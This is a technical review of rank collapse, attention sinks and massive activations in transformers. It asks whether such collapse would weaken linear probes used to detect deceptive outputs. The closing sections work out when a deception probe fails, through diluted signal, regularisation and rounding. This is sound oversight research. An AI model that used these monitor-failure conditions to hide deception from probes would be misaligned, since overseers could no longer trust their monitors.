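$$\rho = \frac{g - 1}{g + n - 1}, \qquad g = (1+\alpha^2)^L.$$

For 128 tokens and 12 layers, $\alpha = 1$ gives a similarity of 0.97, and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$ reduces it to about 0.01. With this scaling, $g$ never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$, so the similarity stays low at any depth. OpenAI's GPT-2 used a related correction, scaling the initial output weights of each step by an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{2L}$ (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, *KiteNorm*, 2026).

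Collapse at initialization also makes a model harder to train. If all the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same. Changing the query and key matrices then has no effect on the output, so their gradients, which the training algorithm uses to adjust them, are zero. For random tokens with the same similarity $\rho$ between every pair, Noci and colleagues find that the squared size of the query gradient is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$. At a similarity of 0.97, it is about 0.1% of its value for perpendicular tokens.

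A standard transformer trained on German-to-English translation with plain gradient descent scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. With the same training method, a model with residual scaling and no layer normalisation scored 32.8. Adjusting the softmax temperature as well raised this to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 that the standard model reached with Adam, the adaptive method usually used to train transformers. The scaling therefore makes it easier for a model to begin learning, but it does not determine how similar the tokens are at the end, because training changes both the attention patterns and the matrices.

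### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network does no averaging across tokens, and it can stretch small differences between them. If it stretches them by at most a factor $\lambda$, Dong and colleagues' bound for one layer rises from $c\,r^3$ to $c\lambda\,r^3$, where $r$ is the size of the differences. Once the differences are small enough, the bound still shrinks with each layer, because cubing reduces it by more than the fixed factor $\lambda$ increases it. With $c = 1$ and $\lambda = 4$, differences of 0.5 give a bound of 0.125 for attention alone and 0.5 with the feed-forward network. Differences of 0.4 give a bound of 0.256 after one full layer and 0.067 after two.

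One drawback of stretching small differences is that the model also reacts more strongly to small changes in its input. A feed-forward network can also enlarge only the differences that remain. It cannot recreate any that are gone, because two tokens with exactly the same vector get exactly the same output.

The ablations on BERT, ALBERT and XLNet found no clear benefit from feed-forward networks, but the unfamiliar inputs make them a poor test. In a cleaner experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite halves of a circle. They then applied it repeatedly to its own output, which makes it equivalent to a deep network with the same weights in every layer. With vectors of 32 coordinates and neither residual connections nor a feed-forward network, the two points converged. Adding either component stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.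 With 128 coordinates, the points hardly converged even without these components.

### Normalisation and attention masks

Wu and colleagues showed that layer normalisation can prevent collapse, because rescaling the tokens at each layer can stop them from converging. Dong and colleagues had concluded that it plays no role, because it amounts to multiplying the token matrix by another matrix, which cannot raise its rank. That argument does not settle whether layer normalisation can keep the rank from falling over many layers.

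Their counterexample has two tokens with two coordinates each and a causal mask. The second token attends equally to both tokens, and there are no residual connections. The learned matrix turns a vector $(x, y)$ into $(x, wx + y)$, with $w$ greater than 1. Take $w = 2$, with the first token at $(0, 1)$ and the second at $(-0.5, -0.866)$. The first token attends only to itself and stays where it is. For the second token, one layer gives

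$$\text{average: } (-0.25,\ 0.067) \;\to\; \text{matrix: } (-0.25,\ -0.433) \;\to\; \text{normalisation: } (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

The average pulls the second token toward the first, the matrix pushes it away again, and normalisation restores its length. Both tokens therefore keep their positions at every layer. Without normalisation, the second token's first coordinate would halve at every layer, and both tokens would converge to $(0, 1)$.

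The two final vectors have full rank, but they lie near a single line. Their anisotropy is 0.93 even though they point in almost opposite directions. Wu and colleagues generalised the example to longer texts and more coordinates. With suitable weights, the token vectors can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full, and for a broad class of texts they never approach rank one.

Normalisation makes it possible for tokens to settle into full-rank arrangements but does not guarantee it. Wu and colleagues prove that if the learned matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still converge exponentially, provided no two of them start more than 90 degrees apart. In simulations, only a fairly small set of starting points led to full-rank arrangements.

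Experiments on BERT also gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues compared versions of the model with different parts removed, using 3,000 128-token Wikipedia excerpts. In attention-only networks with random weights, adding normalisation was enough to keep the distance from the average row well above zero. With trained weights, normalisation helped only when combined with other parts. Residual connections without normalisation made the distance unstable in deep layers, but it stayed fairly steady in the complete transformer.

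They also tested four attention masks, including a causal mask and windows that let each token attend only to itself and its immediate neighbours. Attention-only networks collapsed under all four, but more slowly with the narrower windows, as the bound for masked attention predicts. Some language models, such as Mistral 7B, use much wider sliding windows, mainly to save computation. A window also slows the spread of useful information between tokens. If a text opens with an instruction to lie, information about it may need several layers to reach a probe at the end of the text.

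In four complete trained models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT), the token matrix kept full rank in every layer, and its smallest singular value stayed clearly above zero, but the absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth. As in the counterexample, the tokens came close to a low-dimensional arrangement without becoming identical.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, called an attention sink, which is often a special start token with no meaning of its own. The sink's transformed vector is usually small, so a head that attends mainly to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

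Suppose a head in the two-token example gives 80% of its attention to a start token whose transformed vector is zero, and divides the remaining 20% between the two ordinary tokens in the same proportions as before. This is equivalent to setting $w = 0.2$ in the formula for residual connections. Each layer now multiplies the relative gap by 0.917 instead of 0.75, so 42% of it remains after ten layers instead of 5.6%.

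Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe's transformed vector is the largest and the start token's is the smallest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

One experiment tested whether sinks limit mixing across the whole model. Gemma 7B was given a paragraph about Shakespeare, first with the word "greatest" and then with "best" in its place, to measure how much the representations of all the tokens changed at each layer. Without the start token, attention was much smoother and the changed word affected the other tokens far more. In a related test, prompts asked for the sum of a growing list of numbers, and the final token representations were more spread out around their average when the start token was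 present. This is weaker evidence because the measure of spread also grows with the length of the vectors.

Removing the start token can disturb a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters on text that always began with a start token. Removing it after training reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero, but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a severe failure. The Gemma test therefore cannot cleanly separate the effect of extra mixing from that of an unfamiliar input. Small models trained without a fixed start token usually still formed a sink at whatever token came first, though a weaker one.

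If sinks counteract over-mixing, they should be more common in models trained on longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues trained more of these small models, varying the context length but keeping the total amount of text the same. Those trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks, and the share of heads with a sink rose with context length before levelling off. All the models had similar prediction losses.

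Sinks are also more common in larger models. Barbero and colleagues ran 170 texts through Meta's Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

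This fits the idea that deeper models need more protection from mixing. But the larger models also have wider vectors and many more heads, some of which may do less. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Sinks can also be too strong. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the first token's representation changes little across texts or layers once it has acquired a massive activation, a value far larger than the rest. They argue that this makes attention less responsive to the text. They weakened the sinks, without removing them, by masking some coordinates of the input to attention. With no further training, this raised the model's score from 53.8 to 54.3 on the knowledge test MMLU and from 86.7 to 87.5 on the science test ARC-Challenge. These gains are small and do not show whether the other tokens'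 representations became more or less alike.

### Newer designs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 change how a transformer mixes or rescales its tokens. Some apply layer normalisation where the original transformer did, after adding a step's output to each token (Post-LN). Most current models normalise before each step instead, because deep Post-LN models are hard to train.

Trochelmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer Post-LN model at a high learning rate. Early in training, the tokens became more aligned and the variance of their coordinates grew, and then training failed. Multiplying each step's output by $1/(2L)$, here 1/24, reversed both changes. In the two-token example, this scaling leaves 78% of the relative gap after 12 layers, while an unscaled residual connection leaves 3%.

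Their full method, KiteNorm, adds a second normalisation to each step and a training penalty on variances above 1. In 48-layer models, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.1, compared with 20.2 for a GPT-2-style baseline that normalises before each step. The evidence on token similarity is narrower, since it comes from one attention step of the 12-layer model. KEEL, another Post-LN design from 2026, gives more weight to the old vector instead of shrinking what the layer adds. Trochelmann and colleagues show that the two approaches give the same output if normalisation follows, because only the ratio between the old vector and the layer's addition matters.

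Other designs change the attention weights themselves. Cog Attention and the Differential Transformer allow negative weights, so a head no longer has to compute an average. If the weights in the two-token example were 0.75 and −0.25, the outputs would be −0.25 and 0.75, and the gap would stay at 1. The Integral Transformer (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights positive but averages several sets of attention scores before softmax, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the attention on start tokens and punctuation.

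Kobyzev and colleagues compared the effective rank of attention matrices in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The Integral Transformer had a higher rank than a standard model on 62% of texts in the last layer and on 93% in each of the two layers before it. The Differential Transformer had a higher rank than the standard model on 54%, 71% and 63% of texts, counting back from the last layer. The researchers describe this as reduced rank collapse, but they measured the rank of the attention weights, not of the token representations. If the token representations were already identical, even a full-rank attention matrix would leave them identical. The percentages also don't show how large the differences in rank were.

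Gated attention is more direct. It multiplies attention's output by a learned factor that depends on the input. A factor near zero switches a head off (a small $w$ in the two-token example) without needing a sink.

*Modern Hopfield attention* has the most direct evidence on token similarity. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, derived it from a type of memory network. Each layer combines its own attention scores with a running average of the scores from earlier layers:

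$$H_\ell = \alpha' H_{\ell-1} + (1-\alpha')\,Q_\ell K_\ell^\top,$$

where $Q_\ell$ and $K_\ell$ hold the layer's queries and keys, and softmax turns $H_\ell$ into attention weights. In pure attention, the patterns of different tokens become alike as the tokens do, which is why the differences between tokens shrink so fast. Here some of the scores come from layers where the tokens were still further apart. For attention-only networks, Masumura and Taki prove a bound that shrinks exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially. Because it is an upper bound, it permits slower collapse but does not prove that it occurs.

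In a GPT-2 Medium model trained from scratch with standard attention, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1, so many pairs pointed in the same direction despite the residual connections and feed-forward networks. In one trained from scratch with Hopfield attention, the peak at 1 disappeared and the most common value was very small, although some layers still had a high average similarity. Perplexity fell from 20.9 to 19.6. Hopfield attention also adds a skip connection inside the attention step, so these results do not isolate the effect of reusing scores.

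Masumura and Taki also trained linear probes, but to classify images. They compared probes on two image models, one with standard attention and one with Hopfield attention, using four further datasets. Hopfield attention raised accuracy from 81% to 94% on flowers, from 75% to 88% on food and from 52% to 88% on cars, but lowered it from 95% to 84% on dog breeds. Less similar tokens may have helped on the first three datasets, but evidently were not enough to improve accuracy on the fourth. None of the studies in this section tested a truth or deception probe.

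## Have trained language models collapsed?

Trained language models have not collapsed completely, but their middle layers come close by several common measures. A single token, usually the first, causes much of this because its vector becomes far longer than the others. There is also some evidence that the vectors of the remaining tokens in a text grow more alike with depth. The last-token vectors of different texts, which a probe has to tell apart, show no comparable collapse.

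### The entropy drop in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the entropy of the token matrix at every layer:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

An entropy of $H$ bits corresponds to $2^H$ equally strong directions, so an entropy of zero means all the rows lie along one line.

In six models, including Pythia 410M, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, entropy on 7,500 school maths problems fell sharply in the early layers, stayed low through the middle of the network and recovered toward the end. Code, prose and harder maths problems gave similar curves. Three much larger models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, followed the same pattern but were tested on only one maths problem.

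The drop coincided with a massive activation at the start token, whose vector became thousands of times longer. From one layer to the next, changes in this vector's length and changes in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The layer where the drop occurred depended on the model but not on the text. In Pythia models, the pattern appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

Over-mixing is a poor explanation for this drop. If averaging were the cause, attention should be most diffuse where entropy is lowest, but it became more concentrated there as many heads turned into attention sinks. The massive activation also comes from a part of the network that moves no information between tokens. Shi and colleagues traced it in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where normalisation amplifies the first token more than the others and the feed-forward network then enlarges it greatly. Residual connections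 carry the result into later layers.

### Why one long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation must lower the entropy. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. The proof is short. The largest squared singular value is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the maximum cannot be smaller than their sum.

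Dividing by the total squared length, $M + R$, gives a sharper version of the limit on anisotropy mentioned earlier:

$$\text{anisotropy} \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}.$$

For example, suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with a vector of length 1,000 and the other 99 with vectors of length 1. Then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 99 and anisotropy is at least 0.9999, even if $\alpha$ is zero. The table compares two versions of this text, both with the 99 short vectors perpendicular to the long one. The short vectors are perpendicular to one another in one version and identical in the other. The effective rank uses unsquared singular values, as defined earlier.

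| The 99 ordinary tokens | Rows included | Anisotropy | Entropy (bits) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | All 100 | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 2.05 |
| Perpendicular | Without the first | 0.01 | 6.63 | 99 |
| Identical | All 100 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 1.06 |
| Identical | Without the first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the first token included, anisotropy is the same whether the other tokens are completely distinct or completely collapsed. Subtracting the average row before measuring does not help, because the first token's row is still about 99 times as long as each of the others and anisotropy stays at 0.9999. Leaving out the first row or scaling every row to the same length solves the problem.

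The middle layers of Pythia 410M closely matched the theorem. The largest squared singular value was almost equal to the squared length of the start token, and the measured entropy almost reached the theorem's upper limit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that $\alpha R$ was small compared with $M$. But that would be true for any $\alpha$ once $M$ is much larger than $R$, so it does not show that the other tokens point in different directions.

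The recovery in late layers has a similar explanation. The other tokens' vectors grow until the start token's vector is less than ten times as long as they are, down from more than a thousand times. The start token can still have a large effect, because in a text of 100 tokens, a vector ten times as long as each of the others accounts for about half of the total squared length. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance arises instead because all the vectors start out long and those of the ordinary tokens shrink.

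### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activation causes the drop by zeroing the first layer's feed-forward output in Llama 3 8B for the start token only. The start token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, and removing all the stages eliminated the drop in those models too.

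This is strong evidence that the massive activation causes the drop, but it doesn't show how distinct the other tokens are, partly because the unit is unclear. The paper gives these values in bits but labels the plots "normalized entropy", which usually means entropy as a fraction of its maximum. If a value of 0.5 is in bits, it corresponds to only 1.4 directions, which would still be close to collapse. If it is a fraction of the maximum, it would correspond to ten directions for a 100-token text.

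Removing the sinks also changes how later layers mix the tokens, so the entropy measured afterward is not the entropy of the ordinary tokens in the intact model. A more direct test would leave the model unchanged and drop the first row before computing the entropy.

The token matrix may change in ways other than the massive activation. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) compared texts at the same layer of the same model, before a sink had formed in any of them. They subtracted the average row from each token matrix and summarised the singular values of the result. They then predicted whether a sink would form in the next layer. Adding these summaries to measurements of current attention raised average precision (a ranking score with a maximum of 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. The signal specific to each text was clearest two to three layers before the sink.

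A single extreme value does not explain this result well. In Qwen3, ten texts formed sinks at layer 3 and forty at layer 7, but the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 in both groups. The singular values therefore contain information about more than the length of one token's vector. This does not establish that they indicate growing similarity between tokens, and their predictive strength varied between sets of texts.

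### Do the other tokens become more alike?

Yusupov and colleagues looked for homogenisation, meaning growing similarity between the tokens of a text, in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and tested whether it depends on where the important words are. One language model picked the most important phrase in each of 1,000 film reviews. A second model then rewrote each review twice, once with that phrase at the start and once with it at the end. In all three models, the original reviews had a higher effective rank and lower anisotropy than either rewrite.

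Yusupov and colleagues define these measures over all the tokens in a text, including the first. They mention leaving out the first few tokens only for a plot of attention. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B are among the models in which the start token dominates the middle layers, so effective rank and anisotropy in those layers may be poor measures of the other tokens.

Text length could also produce the difference between originals and rewrites. In the one example that Yusupov and colleagues print in full, the original has about 105 words and the rewrites have about 95 and 80. A shorter text has fewer rows, which limits its rank, and fewer ordinary tokens to offset the first token's long vector, which raises anisotropy. Both effects would push the results in the direction they observed. If the other rewrites were shorter too, length might explain much of the result. Yusupov and colleagues also caution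 that the two measures may reflect artefacts of the rewriting, and that rank measures treat opposite vectors as similar.

Their best evidence for real homogenisation comes from a different measure, the resultant length, which is the length of the average token vector after every vector is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, 0.1 for 100 perpendicular vectors and 0 for two opposite ones. Because every token counts equally, changing the first token of a 100-token text can change the resultant length by at most 0.02. It was notably higher in later layers than in earlier ones, so the ordinary tokens became more aligned.

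In *ShiftRAG*, a more recent study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) also found high covariance between tokens and low effective rank in the deep layers of Gemma 2. They interpret higher covariance as closer alignment between token vectors, but covariance also rises when the vectors grow longer, unless they are first scaled to equal length. Models trained to do both retrieval and text generation had higher covariance and lower effective rank than the original Gemma 2.

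These results are compatible with the late recovery in entropy. As the first token becomes less dominant, the entropy of the whole matrix can rise even while the other tokens move closer together.

Token vectors can also become more closely aligned and still differ from one another. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the second coordinate still separates them. Adding the same large vector to every token vector would raise both the cosine similarity and the resultant length without changing the differences between tokens.

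### Different texts stay apart

All the measurements so far concern the token matrix. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) built the example matrix at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using the last token's vector from each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts.

The average cosine similarity between texts changed little with depth, staying at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The distances between texts grew with depth, mainly because the vectors became longer. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity $\rho$ are $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$ times that length apart, which is 1.26 times for a similarity of 0.2 and 0.63 times for 0.8. Even in Pythia, the vectors for typical texts were far from identical.

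Schulte and Rügamer contrast this with earlier work by Viswanathan and colleagues, who found that tokens of the same prompt become more similar across the layers of a Llama model. Schulte and Rügamer consider this unsurprising, since the tokens of one prompt draw on the same context. Last tokens from different prompts draw on different contexts, and the model has to distinguish between them to predict what comes next.

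However, the entropy of the example matrix rose strongly in early layers and fell again in later ones, so the differences between texts eventually became concentrated in fewer directions. The averages also come from prompts on many subjects, so two texts that differ only in whether an answer is honest could be much closer together than the averages suggest.

Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector does become nearly the same for every text in Qwen3-4B, even though this model adds no start token and the texts begin with different words. But this doesn't hurt probes, because the first token never receives information about the rest of the text.

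### Changes during training

The example matrix also changes as a model learns. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the matrix's effective rank at successive stages of training. They used the last-token vectors of 15,000 web texts, mainly from the final layer. Their numbers are not comparable with those in the table above because they subtracted the average vector first and used squared singular values.

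In the OLMo-2 and Pythia families, effective rank fell quickly at the start of pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. In the Pythia models, most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the second fall.

Li and colleagues reproduced these phases in a simple linear model without attention, provided that some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer coordinates than the vocabulary had tokens. The model separated the common tokens early in training. Later it separated the rare ones too by reusing directions that were already strong, which concentrated more of the variation in those directions. Rank collapse comes from attention averaging between tokens, so a drop in the effective rank of the example matrix can have a different cause.

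After pre-training, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues followed three such stages in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | Rises |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of better and worse responses | Rises |
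| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Automatic checks of its own answers, for example in maths | Falls |

The fall during reinforcement learning coincided with less varied problem-solving. On competition maths problems, the trained model did better than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. This correlation was observed in one series of models, and it concerns the variety of answers, not the distance between honest and deceptive ones.

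Even when effective rank is low, the weaker directions can matter more to a task than the stronger ones, because effective rank only measures how evenly variation is spread over the directions. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from Pythia 1B's representations, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, barely changed (0.838 to 0.849). When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 0.225. The larger OLMo-2 7B scored 0.966 without its ten strongest directions and 0.155 with only those ten.

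*NITP* (2026), which proposes a new pre-training method, uses a third kind of matrix, which pools token vectors from many texts. The average cosine similarity between random pairs of final-layer token vectors rose during training, although the new method kept it lower. Since the pairs came from different sentences, the rise suggests that the vectors share a direction across texts. Pooling makes it impossible to separate similarity within texts from similarity between them.

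### Newer and longer-context models

If massive activations cause most of the entropy drop, it should not appear in models without them, and such models exist. The review *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, an input-dependent gate on each head's output cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the mean largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also found that such gates remove sinks and effectively eliminate massive activations, with little effect on prediction error.

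Attention sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. When all the heads shared one gate score, activations fell but 30.1% of attention stayed on the first token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a masking method that produced stronger sinks than the baseline but much shorter vectors. Conversely, OpenAI's GPT OSS models give each head a built-in way to attend to nothing, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations and low entropy in them. The first token can therefore affect a rank measurement even without a sink, and comparing the lengths of the vectors is a better way to check for its influence.

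*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) avoids the entropy drop in another way, by using vectors with fewer coordinates in the middle layers. In its constant-width baseline, entropy fell almost to zero in those layers, which the paper describes as a collapse of the token representations. But as the 100-token example shows, a single vector with a very large norm could also bring entropy that low while the other tokens remained distinct.

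There is less evidence on long contexts. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 600 million parameters that differed only in how they divided attention among heads. With 32,000-token inputs, models with fewer but wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in the middle layers, especially layers 7 to 19. They were also better at finding information in long texts, averaging a score of 41 with the widest heads and 31 with the narrowest. This links architecture to effective rank at one input length, but does not show whether rank falls as the context grows.

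Such a test would need to exclude the first token or scale all the vectors to equal length. Suppose again that the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1 and are perpendicular to it. Anisotropy is then 0.999 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.97 for one of 32,000, whether the other vectors are distinct or identical. The longer text would look slightly less collapsed even if its ordinary tokens had become much more alike.

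## In principle, when would collapse defeat a linear probe?

A linear probe compares texts with one another, so collapse defeats it when the average difference between honest and deceptive texts becomes small relative to the differences among texts of the same class. Small distances between texts are not a problem by themselves, because larger weights can compensate for them.

### Signal and noise

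A probe turns each text into a score. Suppose deceptive texts score $d$ on average, honest texts score $-d$ on average, and the scores within each class follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The spread comes from differences other than honesty that affect the score, such as subject, wording and length.

Now draw one text at random from each class. The deceptive one scores higher by $2d$ on average, and because both texts vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

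$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| $d$ | $s$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Shrinking both $d$ and $s$ a hundredfold doesn't change the probe's accuracy. Shrinking only $d$, to a tenth of $s$, leaves the probe barely better than chance. In the last row, the classes are ten times closer together than in the top row, but the probe is almost perfect because the noise has shrunk even more.

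Real representations have thousands of coordinates, so the probe also has to find a good direction. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the classes. If both classes have the same covariance, the best weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This is the corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark use, and they point out that it coincides with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. Its AUROC is

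$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\right).$$

No invertible linear map can change this value. If a layer replaced every representation $x$ with $Ax$, the weights $(A^{-1})^\top w$ would give every text the same score as before. Such a map could stretch one direction a millionfold and push the anisotropy of the example matrix close to 1 without changing the best probe's scores. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about image models in *LiDAR*. Because a linear map can change the covariance spectrum arbitrarily, a condition on the spectrum alone may not show how useful a representation is.

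### When the tokens of each text agree

As the earlier example with three statements showed, a probe can still classify texts whose tokens have collapsed completely, as long as different texts keep different vectors. Every token in a text then gets the same score, so using the last token, the mean or the maximum gives the same result.

The probe can no longer locate a lie within a text, though, because every token now gets the same score. This matters if a reviewer has to find one false claim in a long transcript.

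With a causal mask, tokens before a lie contain no information about it unless something earlier, such as an instruction to deceive, predicts it. If a lie runs from token 40 to token 50 and all tokens from 40 onward have the same representation, the probe's score jumps at token 40 and stays high, so it shows where the lie starts but not where it ends.

### When all texts shrink together

Take the last-token vectors from the earlier example, (3,1) for Paris, (1,3) for Lima and (4,1) for Cairo, and move each one 99% of the way toward the point (2,2):

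| Text | Before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 1) | (2.01, 1.99) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Lima is in Norway (false) | (1, 3) | (1.99, 2.01) | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Cairo is in Egypt (true) | (4, 1) | (2.02, 1.99) | 8 | 8 |

Multiplying the original weights, (2.5, −2), by 100 and setting the offset to −99 restores every score. The example matrix now has an anisotropy above 0.9999, so it looks collapsed, but the probe works as well as before. This holds when the probe's weights have no limit and the arithmetic is exact, but real probes usually meet neither condition.

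Logistic regression usually includes a regularisation penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. If collapse shrinks the distances between activations a hundredfold, the weights must be a hundred times larger to produce the same scores, which makes the penalty 10,000 times larger. With the same $\lambda$, the fitted weights therefore stay too small to produce those scores.

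A strong penalty shrinks the probe's weights and changes its direction. Smaller weights alone would make the probabilities less confident without affecting the ranking or AUROC, but a new direction can change both. When the weights are close to zero and the classes are balanced, the training loss falls fastest along the difference of class means, so a heavily penalised logistic regression becomes a difference-of-means probe. Rescaling the representations before fitting, or choosing $\lambda$ separately for each layer, avoids this. Without either step, a layer with small distances can look uninformative when it isn't.

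**Difference of means.** Uniform shrinkage does not affect the direction of the difference of means, but uneven shrinkage does. Suppose representations have two coordinates, each with a noise level of 1. The class means are at ±0.01 on the first coordinate and ±1 on the second, so nearly all the signal is in the second. Now shrink the second coordinate a hundredfold, noise included:

| | Class means | Noise | AUROC, difference of means | AUROC, best probe |
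|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ±(0.01, 1) | (1, 0.01 × 100) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After | ±(0.01, 0.01) | (1, 0.01) | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The difference of means now gives both coordinates the same weight, so noise in the first outweighs the signal in the second. The best linear probe is as accurate as before, because the shrinkage was an invertible linear map.

Sampling error makes this worse. Even if the classes had the same true mean on the noisy coordinate, their sample means would typically differ by about 0.045 with 1,000 texts per class. That is more than twice the real difference of 0.02 on the quiet coordinate, so the resulting probe would perform close to chance.

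Correcting with $\Sigma^{-1}$ solves the problem if there is enough data to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With 4,096 coordinates and fewer texts than that, the estimate has no inverse. Researchers then have to regularise it, which brings back part of the original problem.

Such extreme anisotropy does occur in language models. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) found that a single direction held 99.5% of the variance at layer 14 of Qwen3-0.6B. After Wang scaled every token vector to the same length, the strongest direction held only 5.8%. These measurements used all the tokens of 256 texts, and Wang attributes the dominant direction to massive activations. But anisotropy may be much lower for a probe that reads only last tokens, since massive activations usually occur at the first token.

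**Rounding.** The bfloat16 format keeps about eight significant binary digits, so its values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, and a computer stores 1,000 and 1,001 as the same number. Smaller numbers have finer spacing, so dividing every coordinate by 128 loses essentially nothing. But shrinking vectors toward a common point far from zero can erase the differences between them, because the shared part keeps its size and the spacing stays coarse while the differences shrink.

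In the example with three statements, the values the format can store are 1/64 apart just above 2 and 1/128 apart just below it. After the hundredfold shrinkage, Paris and Cairo both round to about (2.016, 1.992), while Lima rounds to about (1.992, 2.016), so the probe can still separate true from false. After a thousandfold shrinkage, all three round to (2, 2), so no choice of weights can separate them. Converting the stored vectors to a more precise format afterward does not restore the difference.

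Rounding does much less damage when texts still vary for other reasons. Rounding to steps of size $q$ adds an error with a standard deviation of about $q/\sqrt{12}$, which is 1.15 for values near 1,000. If a coordinate of that size has $d = 1$ and $s = 8$, rounding lowers $d/s$ only from 0.125 to 0.124, even though $d$ is smaller than one step. The class averages still differ because whether a particular text rounds up or down depends on its other features. The texts of ones and zeros that Barbero and colleagues studied don't have this other variation, because the two texts in a pair are identical apart from one extra token.

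### When the classes converge faster than the noise

Rounding sets a minimum noise level, so continued shrinkage eventually reduces the signal more than the noise. Attention can have the same effect in exact arithmetic.

Suppose one token in a text of $n$ tokens has the value 1 if the text is deceptive and −1 if it is honest. The other tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the last token attends equally to all $n$. Its attention output has

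$$d = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n}, \qquad \frac{d}{s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

Signal and noise both shrink as the text grows, but the signal shrinks faster, so AUROC falls from 0.92 for two tokens to 0.68 for ten and 0.56 for 101. A probe that averages token vectors dilutes a local signal in the same way. An attention head that attends sharply to the one informative token avoids this dilution.

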